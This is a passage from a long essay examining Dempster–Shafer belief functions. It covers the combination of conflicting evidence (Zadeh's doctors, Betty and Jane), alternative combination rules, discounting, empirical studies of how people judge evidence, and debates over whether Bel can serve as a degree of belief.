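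The die is persuasive, but the coin is the case in which the report favours neither answer. A person who already had good grounds for giving p a probability of 0.9 would keep it at 0.9 after the toss, even by Dempster's rule. You know before the toss that you will end up at 0.5 whatever it shows. If that is a reason to have a Bel of 0.5 in p, you had the reason all along, and if it isn't, the gap between Bel and Pl has closed without any evidence about p, as it did for Art. So belief functions avoid dilation in heads only by treating the probability of p as precisely known, which undermines the distinction between ignorance and a known chance that Smith values in them.

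### Belief inertia

Smith's case is stronger on belief inertia, which is the failure of a very uncertain belief to respond to evidence. In another of White's examples, a test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, and we have no evidence about which. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever chemical is present, reports X. White says we should obviously be 90 per cent confident that the report is accurate.

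A credal set that represents complete ignorance includes every starting probability x for chemical X. The test changes each of them to

0.9x / [0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)].

If x is 0.5, the result is 0.9. But when x is close to 0 the result is still close to 0, and when x is close to 1 the result is close to 1, so the whole set still runs from 0 to 1. Ten positive tests in a row would not change this. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), the statisticians Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng show that someone who updates this way, which they call the generalised Bayes rule, can learn nothing without prior information, however strong the data.

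If we leave out the extreme starting values and assume x lies between 0.1 and 0.9, one positive test moves the range to between 0.5 and about 0.99. But the answer then depends on where we set the limits, and Smith quotes Joyce's own question about what could justify one choice over another when we have no evidence.

Dempster's rule needs no starting value for X, so we begin with the vacuous belief function. Smith represents the test result by a mass of 0.9 on {X} and 0.1 on the whole frame, which raises the Bel of X from 0 to 0.9. The 0.1 seems misplaced, because this test reports the opposite of the truth when it is wrong. A wrong report of X therefore means that the tube contains Y, and the 0.1 should go to {Y}. Smith treats the coin this way, assigning the half that does not support p to not-p. The correction lowers the Pl of X from 1 to 0.9 but leaves its Bel at 0.9, so belief still responds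 to the test.

Dempster's rule, rather than the use of belief functions as such, prevents the inertia. If we started with a vacuous belief function over both the contents of the tube and the test result, added the test's accuracy as a constraint, and conditioned the credal set as Fagin and Halpern do, the range would again be 0 to 1. That range is correct if we are asking how often tubes that test positive contain X, since we don't know how common X is. The 0.9 measures support, as it did for the blood analyser, and is not a lower bound on that frequency.

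## What do the two numbers mean after conflicting evidence is combined?

Betty, who is reliable 90 per cent of the time, says a tree has fallen on Shafer's car. Jane, who is just as reliable, says no tree has fallen on it. To apply Dempster's rule, we pair each of Betty's focal sets with each of Jane's, and in one pair the two sets have no answer in common.

| | Jane reliable (0.9): no tree fell | Jane unreliable (0.1): either answer |
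|---|---|---|
| **Betty reliable (0.9): a tree fell** | impossible: 0.81 | a tree fell: 0.09 |
| **Betty unreliable (0.1): either answer** | no tree fell: 0.09 | either answer: 0.01 |

Reliable witnesses tell the truth, so these two cannot both be reliable. The 0.81 is the conflict, the mass that falls on the empty set. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other masses by the 0.19 that remains, so that they add up to 1 again. This step is called normalisation. If K is the conflict, the full rule for any non-empty A is

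m(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K).

"A tree fell" now has a Bel of 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and a Pl of 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. "No tree fell" has the same values.

Normalisation makes Bel a conditional probability. The 0.47 is the chance that Betty is reliable and Jane is not, given that they are not both reliable. Pearl likewise describes the combined Bel as the probability that a proof exists, given that the items of evidence do not contradict each other.

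### A small gap without good evidence

If a film crew tosses a fair coin to decide whether to drop a tree on the car, Bel and Pl are both 0.5. The two conflicting witnesses give almost the same values, with a gap of 0.05 between Bel and Pl, half the gap left by Betty's testimony alone. The gap shrinks as the witnesses become more reliable. If both have reliability p, it is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 0.33 when p is 0.5 and 0.005 when p is 0.99.

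The gap between Bel and Pl is still the probability that the evidence proves neither answer. That happens only if both witnesses are unreliable, which is unlikely when the witnesses are good. So the evidence almost certainly proves one answer, but we can't tell which. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, write that a narrow interval between Bel and Pl "signifies strong confidence", but here the interval is narrow even though we have no idea whether a tree fell.

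Further testimony doesn't distinguish the two situations either. Suppose a third witness, also 90 per cent reliable, says that a tree fell. Bel rises to 0.908 if we start from the two conflicting witnesses and to 0.909 if we start from the coin. Yet an investigator would treat the situations differently, because they could ask where Betty and Jane were standing but would have nothing similar to ask about a fair coin.

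We can keep the missing information by recording K separately. Shafer uses the "weight of conflict", the logarithm of 1/(1 − K), which is about 1.7 for Betty and Jane. Nic Wilson argued that a valid analysis would not produce an extremely high weight of conflict. Shafer agrees that too much conflict is a sign of a problem, but expects the weight to grow as evidence accumulates, so no fixed threshold works. For example, if each new item conflicts with the earlier ones to degree 0.1, fifty such items leave only 0.5 per cent of the mass, even though no single conflict is serious.

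### When is it right to discard the conflict?

If Betty says something we know to be false, she must be unreliable on this occasion. Her testimony then supports nothing, so the belief function based on it is vacuous. Shafer justifies normalisation by extending this reasoning to coded messages, where dropping the codes that produce nonsense is ordinary Bayesian conditioning.

He adds the condition that the senders must not choose their messages in a systematically misleading way. The simplest way to ensure this is for them to know nothing about the codes. A sender who knew the list of codes could pick a true message for which the surviving codes would mislead us. With two senders, the codes must also be independent, and neither code may influence what the other sender chooses to say.

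Pearl accepts the condition for coded messages because they all come from someone who knows the truth, and the truth is consistent. He does not accept it for planning. Suppose only Ann and Ben can teach a Monday class, and each has an independent 0.5 chance of being unavailable. There is a 0.25 chance that Ben will have to teach because he is available and Ann is not. There is also a 0.25 chance that neither is available, which is the conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and raises Ben's figure to 1/3. That is too high for someone drawing up the timetable, since the class may have to be cancelled.

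If we learn years later that the class did take place, 1/3 becomes the right answer to "What was the chance that Ben had no choice?" Pearl, who used a construction project as his example, could find only backward-looking cases like this one where both parts of the calculation make sense. In planning, people may want to know the chance that something is unavoidable, but they can't assume that a workable plan exists. In diagnosis, they can assume the evidence is consistent, but they usually want to know whether a part is faulty, not whether they can prove it.

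### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to normalisation is Lotfi Zadeh's example of two doctors who examine a patient with meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Their focal sets overlap only on the tumour, which gets a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 before normalisation. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. After normalisation the tumour has a mass of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so its Bel and Pl are both 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

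Dezert, Tchamova and Han get the same certainty with masses of 0.90 and 0.10 in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, which traces the example to a 1979 memo. The sizes of the masses don't matter as long as each doctor assigns some mass to the tumour and none to the other doctor's diagnosis.

Defenders of the rule reply that each doctor ruled out the other's diagnosis, the first by giving concussion a plausibility of 0 and the second by giving meningitis a plausibility of 0. If both are right about what they ruled out, the patient must have a tumour. According to *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes more from the modelling than from the rule. A Bayesian who treated the two opinions as independent likelihoods and multiplied them would also become certain of a tumour, unless the prior excluded it.

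This reply seems correct, but it also shows how much depends on the difference between zero and almost zero. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, pointed out that the two can lead to very different results. Suppose each doctor moves a little mass from the favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's:

| Mass each doctor gives the other's diagnosis | Bel and Pl of a tumour |
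|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |

Few doctors could say whether their probability for a rival diagnosis is zero or one in ten thousand.

He, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove in *FNBT* that when a focal set from one source overlaps none of the other's, Dempster's rule gives zero plausibility to some answer that was possible according to one source, and no later evidence can raise it. If a laboratory test now supports meningitis to degree 0.9999, the belief in a tumour is still exactly 1, because the rule counts the test's support for meningitis as conflict and discards it.

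In another example from Dezert and colleagues, one doctor's opinion has no effect. The first doctor gives 0.6 to meningitis and 0.4 to "meningitis or concussion", while the second gives 0.6 to a tumour, 0.3 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 to the whole frame. The conflict is 0.6, and the combined masses are exactly the first doctor's. Dezert and colleagues call this abnormal. But the problem again comes from a zero, because the second doctor's evidence concerns only whether the patient has a tumour, and the first doctor has already ruled that out by giving it zero plausibility.

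### Trusting the doctors a little less

A doctor can be wrong about what is impossible, and the usual way to allow for this is discounting. If we trust a source to degree α, we multiply all its masses by α and add the remaining 1 − α to the mass of the whole frame. Haenni and Hartmann's *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* develops a general model of such sources within Dempster–Shafer theory.

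If each doctor is trusted at 0.9, the first doctor's masses are 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on the whole frame. The second doctor's masses are the same, with concussion in place of meningitis. The conflict is now about 0.81, and the tumour's share of the remaining mass is small.

| Trust in each doctor | Bel(tumour) | Pl(tumour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
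| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.063 |

If each doctor's reliability is 0.9, meningitis and concussion each have a Bel of 0.47 and a Pl of 0.52, much like the two answers about the tree. The belief in a tumour would exceed one half only if each doctor's opinion were worthless in fewer than about one in 20,000 cases.

We must discount the doctors' reports before combining them. If we combine first and then discount the result with α = 0.81, the chance that both doctors are trustworthy, the tumour still has a Bel of 0.81. He et al. object that discounting needs an expert to choose α, which is subjective and costly. That is true, but anyone who doesn't discount is also choosing a value, α = 1.

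Dezert and colleagues think the rule itself is at fault, and they designed an electrical circuit to test it. Each "doctor" is a branch that feeds three light-emitting diodes, one per disease. The first branch sends about 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis diode, none through the concussion diode and 3.6 through the tumour diode. The second branch swaps the meningitis and concussion currents. With both branches on, the diodes receive about 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the total current, which is close to the average of the two opinions and very different from Dempster's result.

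However, the circuit adds currents, so it necessarily gives something like an average. Each branch correctly describes what happens when it alone is on, whereas the doctors disagree about a single patient. Averaging also fails for witnesses who agree. If two independent witnesses are each 90 per cent reliable, averaging gives 0.9, but the chance that at least one is reliable is 0.99.

### Where else can the conflict go?

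Smets's model leaves the conflict on the empty set instead of normalising. Betty's and Jane's reports then give "a tree fell" a Bel of 0.09 and a Pl of 0.10, with 0.81 on the empty set. The film crew's coin gives 0.5 for both, with nothing on the empty set, so the two cases no longer look alike. Dividing Bel and Pl by 1 minus the mass on the empty set still gives Dempster's numbers.

Without normalisation, Bel can be low either because little evidence supports a hypothesis or because conflicting evidence has moved belief to the empty set. The short-sighted witness's testimony put 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on the whole frame. If we then learn for certain that Mary is the murderer, her Bel and Pl are both 0.2, and the other 0.8 is on the empty set. To see that 0.2 represents certainty here, we have to compare it with the belief in the whole frame, which is also 0.2.

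According to Smets, mass on the empty set may measure the conflict between sources, or it may mean that the true answer is missing from the frame. Shafer replies that the frame should allow for a missing answer from the start. If we add "some other illness" to Zadeh's example and neither doctor's evidence counts against it, the combined masses are 0.9999 on "some other illness" and 0.0001 on "a tumour or some other illness", and there is no conflict to normalise. This conclusion is sensible if the doctors' tests exclude each other's diagnoses. Shafer's approach doesn't help in the tree example, because the tree either fell or did not, so there is no other possibility to add.

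Mass on the empty set stays there in every later combination, because the empty set has no answers in common with any other set. Lefèvre and Elouedi, in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, note that this mass tends to 1 as the number of combinations grows. A single dissenter can make the unnormalised numbers hard to use. If nine witnesses like Betty report a fallen tree and one denies it, the empty set has a mass of 0.9 and "a tree fell" has a Bel of 0.1. Normalisation raises that Bel to above 0.9999999.

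He and colleagues describe two other proposals from the 1980s. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to the whole frame, as if disagreement were ignorance. A 1988 rule by Dubois and Prade gives each conflicting product to the union of the two focal sets, so that "meningitis" against "concussion" becomes "meningitis or concussion". For Zadeh's doctors the results are:

| What happens to the conflict | Bel and Pl of a tumour | Bel and Pl of meningitis |
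|---|---|---|
| Discarded (Dempster) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Stays on the empty set (Smets) | 0.0001 and 0.0001 | 0 and 0 |
| Moves to the whole frame (Yager) | 0.0001 and 1 | 0 and 0.9999 |
| Moves to unions (Dubois and Prade) | 0.0001 and 0.02 | 0 and 0.99 |

Yager's result loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely. The last row keeps it, and its numbers have a clear meaning if we assume that at least one doctor is right when the two contradict each other. *Zadeh Example* gets the same numbers by assuming that at least one source is right even when the sources agree. That is too cautious for ordinary testimony, because a second witness who confirmed Betty's report would lower the belief from 0.9 to 0.81. Dubois and Prade's rule avoids this by using unions only for contradictory pairs, but its results can depend on the order in which we combine the sources.

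### The same evidence counted twice

A high conflict is at least a sign that something may be wrong, but double counting gives no such sign. Suppose the short-sighted witness's report reaches the investigators through two newspapers. If they combine the two stories as independent evidence, the belief that a man did it rises from 0.8 to 0.96, as it would with a second witness, and the gap between belief and plausibility falls from 0.2 to 0.04. With five newspapers, the belief is 0.9997. The conflict is zero in each case, but the belief should still be 0.8, because all the stories are worthless if the witness was drunk.

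Destercke and Dubois write in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions* that when people don't know how sources depend on each other, they usually require an idempotent rule, meaning that combining a belief function with itself changes nothing. Such a rule avoids counting the same evidence twice when two newspapers repeat one source. But it also leaves the belief at 0.8 when two independent witnesses give identical reports that each support a claim to degree 0.8, although 0.96 would be right.

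Another approach is to model the dependence between the sources. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by allowing any joint distribution of mass over pairs of focal sets, with multiplying the masses as a special case. If two witnesses' reports each give a belief of 0.8 to the same claim, the combined belief can then be anything from 0.8, if the witnesses are always drunk at the same time, to 1, if they are never both drunk.

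Dependence matters even more for Betty and Jane. Suppose both looked at the street through the same fog, so that either both are reliable or both are unreliable. Because they contradict each other, both must be unreliable, so "a tree fell" has a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 1. The small gap between 0.47 and 0.53 depends as much on the assumption of independence as on the quality of the witnesses.

### Recent measures of conflict

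The mass on the empty set is a poor measure of disagreement. If two doctors both give 1/3 to each of the three diseases, their opinions are identical, but combining them puts a mass of 2/3 on the empty set. Martin writes in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that this mass "is not really a conflict". Researchers have proposed many alternatives, mostly for combining the outputs of sensors or automatic classifiers.

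He and colleagues look for cases in which the sources considered different lists of answers. In their example, two classifiers have each learned to recognise two species of iris, with only one species in common. Their method treats a source's support for an answer as rejecting only the other answers on that source's list. The first doctor's 0.99 for meningitis therefore means "not a tumour" and goes to {meningitis, concussion}. After both doctors' masses are reassigned this way, there is no conflict when Dempster's rule combines them. A tumour then has a Bel and Pl of 0.0001, and meningitis has a Bel of about 0.01 and a Pl of 0.99.

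Bel is defined as the total support for a hypothesis, and that definition still holds after the evidence is combined if the doctors never considered each other's diagnoses. But the method assumes that a source never considered any answer to which it gave no mass. If the first doctor had ruled out concussion with a scan, the method would discard that finding.

Li and colleagues instead criticize the usual conflict coefficient for ignoring how vague each source is. Their "chaos-conflict" measure combines disagreement between sources with uncertainty inside each one. Their similarity formula gives a score of about 0.43 to two sources that both assign 1/3 to each of three answers, and a score of 1 to two sources that are certain of the same answer. They also weight each source by how much it helped or harmed past decisions in similar circumstances. Then they mix a cautious rule like Dubois and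 Prade's with a weighted consensus, giving the cautious rule more weight when conflict is high.

On 16 data sets, the method averaged an F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, of 85.78 out of 100, ahead of eight other methods based on belief functions. The weighting by past performance contributed most. It resembles Shafer's practice of judging evidence by how often similar evidence proved reliable, but the weights come from the success of whole decisions, not from checking whether each source was reliable. Li and colleagues define Bel as minimal support and Pl as maximal potential support, but their classification scores cannot be used to test those definitions. The method picks the label with the highest combination of Bel and Pl, and the F1 score depends only on those picks, so halving all the combined values would leave the score unchanged.

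## Can Bel be a person's degree of belief?

Betty's testimony gives "a tree fell on the car" a Bel of 0.9. People who call this number a "belief" have meant different things by it, though the name suggests a person's state of mind. The term could be descriptive, meaning that people who hear testimony like Betty's are confident to degree 0.9. It could be normative, meaning that they ought to be that confident, whatever they actually feel. Or it could be another name for the support reading, in which Bel measures what the testimony establishes and leaves open how confident anyone should be.

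Smith defends the norm. Smets takes a similar view, since he defines belief as the strength of an agent's opinion, though he adds that the agent might be a robot or a piece of software.

### Do people judge evidence this way?

Bel has little support as a description of people's actual degrees of belief. When Tversky asked whether belief functions fitted people's behaviour better than Bayesian probabilities, Shafer answered that they could not account for the "biases" that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found in untrained reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, probability theory does not adequately describe anyone's actual degrees of belief either, but is a theory of how an ideal reasoner's should behave.

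Psychologists have asked the narrower question of whether people can judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, as distinct from how likely the hypothesis is, and whether those judgments follow the rules for belief functions.

Briggs and Krantz (1992), in *Judging the strength of designated evidence*, gave people short stories with one or two items of evidence for each of two logically independent hypotheses, and asked them to judge only certain items. Different groups judged the same items with different evidence around them. In the second experiment the surrounding evidence made no difference, even when it contradicted the hypothesis. So people can weigh one item and set the rest aside, as Shafer's method requires. But they also committed the conjunction fallacy by judging "A and B" to be better supported than A alone. No belief function allows this, because any focal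 set inside "A and B" is also inside A. A simple instruction made the error much less common.

Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, asked whether people could learn to express their judgments about an imaginary legal case as belief functions. They could, but only 59 per cent of the answers about single items of evidence had the form appropriate to that evidence. Curley improved the training and tried again with 66 graduate students, none of whom were studying law.

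In Curley's case, someone has shot an executive in his office, and the police are sure that one of seven suspects did it alone. Each item of evidence implicates some of them. For example, the victim had recently fired A, B and E. The students gave strengths adding up to 1 to one or more sets of suspects, which made each answer a mass function. A student who thought the firings moderately incriminating might put 0.4 on {A, B, E} and 0.6 on all seven. The students judged 18 items one at a time, then four pairs and 17 triples. Nobody told them how to combine items.

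This time 95 per cent of the answers about single items put mass only on the implicated set, the whole frame, or both. The strengths were sensible too. A matching blood type averaged 0.83, and being a baseball fan, when a valuable baseball was missing from the office, averaged 0.21. As evidence accumulated, the students held less in reserve:

| Items judged together | Average mass on the whole frame |
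|---|---|
| One | 0.53 |
| Two | 0.32 |
| Three | 0.20 |

When items conflicted, the average mass on the frame was 0.27. Dempster's rule, applied to each student's own answers about the single items, predicted 0.25, and Yager's rule, which moves conflict to the frame, predicted 0.44. Individual answers matched Dempster's rule less closely than the average did. In 219 of the 524 answers, students left less mass on the frame than Dempster's rule predicted, and in 127 they left more than Yager's rule predicted. Only 25 students had a consistent pattern. Seventeen kept moving mass towards the suspects despite the conflict, and eight pulled it back from them.

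The students also gave single suspects more mass than they should have. If one item implicated A and D and another implicated D alone, some put mass on A alone as well as on D alone, although nothing pointed to A in particular. They did something like this in 29 per cent of the cases where it was possible. Curley suggests that they were preparing to act, since only one person could be guilty.

These results show that people can report support when someone teaches them a notation for it, but they are much weaker evidence about confidence. The training explained what mass on a set means, the form asked for sets, and the instructions asked how the evidence "implicates" the suspects. Curley did not also ask the students how likely each suspect was to be guilty, so we can't tell whether they distinguished support from confidence. A student who put 0.6 on the whole frame may still have had a definite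 hunch about who did it.

### Smith's defence

Smith's argument for the norm starts from the idea that a person's degrees of belief should respect the evidence. He adds that having no evidence for a claim warrants no belief in it, and that evidence for a claim and evidence against it are separate. Because Bel fits these ideas, he interprets it as directly as others interpret subjective probability, with 0 as the weakest possible strength of belief and 1 as the greatest.

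In the main example, Max knows nothing about the bias of a coin. If his degrees of belief must be probabilities, he has to give heads a number, perhaps 0.5 because he has no reason to favour either side, or 0.3 on a whim. A laboratory then examines the coin and reports that its chance of heads is the number he chose. Max now has excellent evidence where he had none, but his degree of belief is the same. With a belief function, heads and tails each start with a Bel of 0, and a reported chance of 0.5 raises both to 0.5.

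Many philosophers agree that a single probability represents Max's ignorance poorly, but would represent it by the set of all probability functions. They reason that his evidence rules out none of them, so he should not rule any out either. Smith replies that they assume what they need to prove, that belief must consist of probability functions. He also denies that the evidence in such cases is vague. He argues that having no evidence is a definite position, just as having no money is. If a reliable source says only that a woman did it, that is definite evidence about women and no evidence about Anne.

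He is right that the set of probabilities does not follow, but neither does the belief function. As we have seen, a set of probabilities can exactly represent some evidence that a belief function cannot, such as the news that no suspect's probability exceeds one half.

It is harder to say whether Max should have zero *confidence* in heads. Smith supports the zero with the case of a parent who hears that someone at the school was caught smoking and, plainly unfairly, tells his daughter he has reason to believe it was her. But suppose the school has only two pupils. The report still doesn't single out the daughter, and Bel that she did it is still 0, yet it would be strange for the parent not to worry at all. The accusation is unfair because it misstates his evidence, but it doesn't follow that he should have no confidence that she did it.

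### Tails, after the coin lands heads

A referee for Smith's paper raised another difficulty. Suppose you see the coin land heads. Before the toss you had no evidence for tails, so tails had a Bel of 0. Now you have conclusive evidence against tails, and its Bel is still 0. If Max's unchanging 0.5 was a fault in probability theory, Bel seems to have the same fault.

Smith answers that there was no reason for your belief in tails to change, because you had no evidence *for* tails before the toss and have none now. You gained evidence for heads, so your belief in heads rose from 0 to 1. Under a probability function, a rise in one belief requires an equal fall in the other, whereas a belief function can raise one without changing the other.

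He gives two good cases to show why they should. In the first, a detective with ten hidden microphones hears a woman's voice, but a programming error has mixed up the channels, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that the voice came from the scene of the crime. In the second, the detective has no microphones but learns that a crime syndicate chose the culprit by tossing a biased coin, with a 10 per cent chance of a woman and a 90 per cent chance of a man.

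| Evidence | Bel(a woman) | Bel(a man) | Pl(a woman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The voice | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| The biased coin | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A voice from the wrong place, like a drunk witness's report, gives no reason to suspect a man, whereas a coin that did not choose a woman chose a man. Smith compares this to the difference in mathematics between failing to prove a statement and disproving it, and notes that both Leibniz and Bernoulli recognised such one-sided evidence.

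All this is persuasive about evidence, but less so about how confident the detective should be. After learning about the coin, she should say that the culprit probably wasn't a woman. After hearing the voice, she has a slight reason to suspect a woman and none to suspect a man. Yet Bel(a woman) is 0.1 both times. Similarly, Bel(tails) is 0 both for someone who has watched the coin land heads and for someone still waiting for the toss. As with the fallen tree, we also need Pl to distinguish such cases, so Bel(A) alone does not give a person's degree of belief in A.

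Smith's model is also closer to its rival than he suggests once we include Pl. He objects that a set of probabilities cannot represent the voice as changing only the belief in "a woman" and not the belief in "a man", because the highest probability of "a man" has to fall from 1 to 0.9. But Pl(a man) also falls from 1 to 0.9 in his own model.

### 0.7 or 0.85?

In Smets's murder witness example, the same question is how sure a person should say they are that the killer is male. Bel(male) is 0.7, while a probability analysis with an even prior gives 0.85. Smets calls the 0.7 "justified" and the extra 0.15 "random", and keeps only the 0.7.

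The clear advantage of the 0.7 is that we know where it came from. The other 0.15 depends on how we describe the possibilities. If we start from ten equally likely suspects, seven of them men, the same formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. Smets adds that a court may not convict someone on the grounds that most crimes are committed by people like him. That is a good reason to keep such statistics out of a verdict, but it doesn't show that a detective who knows them should be no surer than 0.7.

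Now ask how sure you are that the killer is female. Bel gives 0, and if you answer "0.7 that it's a man and 0 that it's a woman", most people will want to know what happened to the rest. The philosopher James Joyce has an argument that turns this reaction into a theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a degree of belief in a true claim is more accurate the closer it is to 1, and a degree of belief in a false claim is more accurate the closer it is to 0. Beliefs are defective if some alternative would be more accurate however things turn out. One common way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the squared distances from the truth:

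| Beliefs in "male" and "female" | Inaccuracy if the killer is male | Inaccuracy if the killer is female |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |

The second pair does better in both cases. Whenever there is a gap, adding half of it to both Bel(A) and Bel(not-A) reduces the inaccuracy by half the square of the gap, whether A is true or false. For Max's coin the gap is 1, so replacing 0 and 0 with 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the inaccuracy from 1 to 0.5.

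Any pair that adds up to 1 and gives "male" between about 0.79 and 0.86 beats 0.7 and 0 in both cases, so the argument doesn't single out 0.85. It also depends on squaring the distances, since with plain distances the two pairs in the table tie. The more important question is whether Bel should be measured against the truth at all. Scoring it this way treats a Bel of 0 as the ideal response to a false claim, whereas for Smith and Smets 0 means only that nothing supports the claim. Curley makes the same distinction between truth, which scoring rules use to test a judgment, and justification, which is the standard for judgments of support.

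That reply saves Bel from the argument, but the right answer to "how sure are you?" then depends on what the question means. If it asks for your best estimate of whether the killer is male, Joyce's test is fair, and 0.7 with 0 fails it. If it asks how strongly your evidence supports the claim that the killer is male, 0.7 is right, and 0.85 includes 0.15 that your evidence doesn't support. People ask the question in both senses. A defender of the norm has to say that confidence should follow the second. Saying that belief should respect the evidence doesn't establish this, since a Bayesian with an even prior also responds to everything the witness said.

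### Pearl's faulty component

Pearl objects that we usually want the probability that a proposition is true, not the probability that it can be proved. Diagnosis is the clearest example. An engineer looking for a fault wants to know how likely it is that a certain component is faulty, not how likely it is that the component *must* be faulty because nothing else explains the fault. An engineer who relied on the second probability might test and replace the wrong parts. Pearl notes that the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi had made similar criticisms.

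For example, suppose a machine has stopped because either its pump or its valve has failed. A tester works properly on 40 per cent of machines, where it shows the faulty part. On the rest, it shows "pump" whatever is wrong. On this machine it shows "pump", so "pump" has a Bel of 0.4 and "valve" has a Bel of 0, and anyone who takes Bel as their degree of belief will open the pump first. But suppose valves cause 90 in every 100 of these breakdowns. The tester will show "pump" for all 10 pump failures and for 54 of the 90 valve failures, so only 10 of its 64 "pump" readings will be right.

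Shafer would not ignore the repair records either. If we enter them as a second item of evidence, Dempster's rule gives the same 10 in 64. His reply to Pearl concerns the case with no records. Shafer complains that Pearl talks about the probability that something is true "without first asking whether there is such a probability", or what argument could produce it. Sometimes no such probability exists. Shafer says people turn to belief functions because they sometimes cannot construct a convincing direct probability, and that they would not otherwise prefer Bel.

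A disagreement about the word "belief" underlies this. Pearl uses "knowledge" for judgments about how things generally go, such as that birds fly, and "evidence" for the impact of what actually happened, such as that Tweety is a bird. A belief, such as that Tweety flies, combines the two. By that definition, the tester's 0.4 is evidence and does not become a belief until we add what we know about valves. Shafer thinks the distinction between knowledge and evidence doesn't match ordinary usage. He says that most of what he knows, such as that his shirt is white or that he is in Maine, has nothing to do with general tendencies, and that his evidence often includes frequencies. He suspects that the distinction only makes Bayesian theory sound like common sense, by suggesting that our information comes naturally sorted into priors and likelihoods.

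Shafer is right that an engineer without records can't simply look up the probability that the pump is faulty. But the engineer still wants to know about the pump, and the lack of a good answer doesn't make 0.4 the probability of a fault. The 0.4 measures how far today's reading settles the matter. An engineer who understands this will know that a 0 for "valve" is no reason not to check the valve.

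### Constructing a degree of belief

So far we have assumed that a person has a degree of belief and that we can ask whether Bel matches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes subjective probability in roughly this way, as something unobservable in the person that betting behaviour measures imperfectly. Smets likewise says that belief is not directly observable and can be seen only when someone makes a decision. Shafer, by contrast, thinks that people often have no degree of belief to measure until they do some work to form one.

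Situations like games of chance, where a known frequency is also the right degree of belief, are rare. In other situations, a person forms a degree of belief by comparing their evidence with a standard case, such as an urn or a witness of known reliability, and judging how well the two match. Shafer says this applies to Bayesian arguments as much as to his own.

Shafer and Tversky call this a thought experiment that produces a degree of belief in *Weighing Evidence*, and they treat Bayesian theory and belief functions as two languages for carrying it out. In the published version, *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, they compare the mind to a pan balance. A balance gives an object's weight only after someone puts the object in one pan and known weights in the other, and the result can depend on how carefully they do it.

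Shafer's favourite example is his own house in Kansas, which earlier owners had built in stages. He wanted to remove the wall between the kitchen and the next room. One of those two rooms must have been the original building, and he wanted to know which. He had hints from the ceiling and the crawl space, some talk with neighbours, and his experience of how people do things in Kansas. No statistical model covered any of this. He judged the items separately and combined them with belief functions, and he also did a Bayesian analysis. In his view, each analysis was a way of making up his mind about the hints, so it would be a mistake to ask which came closer to the degree of belief he had really held all along.

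This also explains Shafer's answer when Tversky asked whether the rules for belief functions were descriptive or normative. Shafer said "Neither", because he saw them as a way of assessing and combining evidence that may or may not give a persuasive result in a particular problem. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a third word, "prescriptive", for models that we judge by whether they help people make better decisions. Shafer didn't think this word was much better. He preferred to call a belief-function analysis a legitimate argument, or one medicine in the pharmacy, which a decision analyst might prescribe and which might still fail.

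This is a much weaker claim than Smith's. Smith thinks that Max's evidence warrants a Bel of 0 in heads, so that someone in Max's position who is fairly confident of heads has made a mistake. For Shafer, a person who finds the comparison with Betty unconvincing has broken no rule and may look for a better one. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that the theory gives little help when two people choose different comparisons. If one person's vivid memory seems to her like a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time, and a friend thinks 60 per cent is more accurate, the calculus works equally well with either number.

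Briggs and Krantz's experiments are more relevant to this view than to Smith's. People can construct a belief item by item only if they can judge each item of evidence without being influenced by the others, and the participants could do so. Briggs and Krantz conclude that researchers could therefore build a proper numerical scale of evidence strength, which Krantz had pressed Shafer for at Stanford.

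### A lottery with a thousand tickets

People also believe things outright, such as that the bank is open, without attaching a number. According to the Lockean thesis, you should believe a claim outright when your degree of belief in it exceeds some threshold. If degrees of belief are probabilities, this leads to a paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. If the threshold is 0.99, you should believe that it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. You then believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win.

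The rule "believe a claim when its Bel is high" doesn't avoid this in the standard case, though it would count in Bel's favour if it did. We know the draw is fair, so each ticket has a mass of 0.001, the belief function is additive, and the Bel that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, as before.

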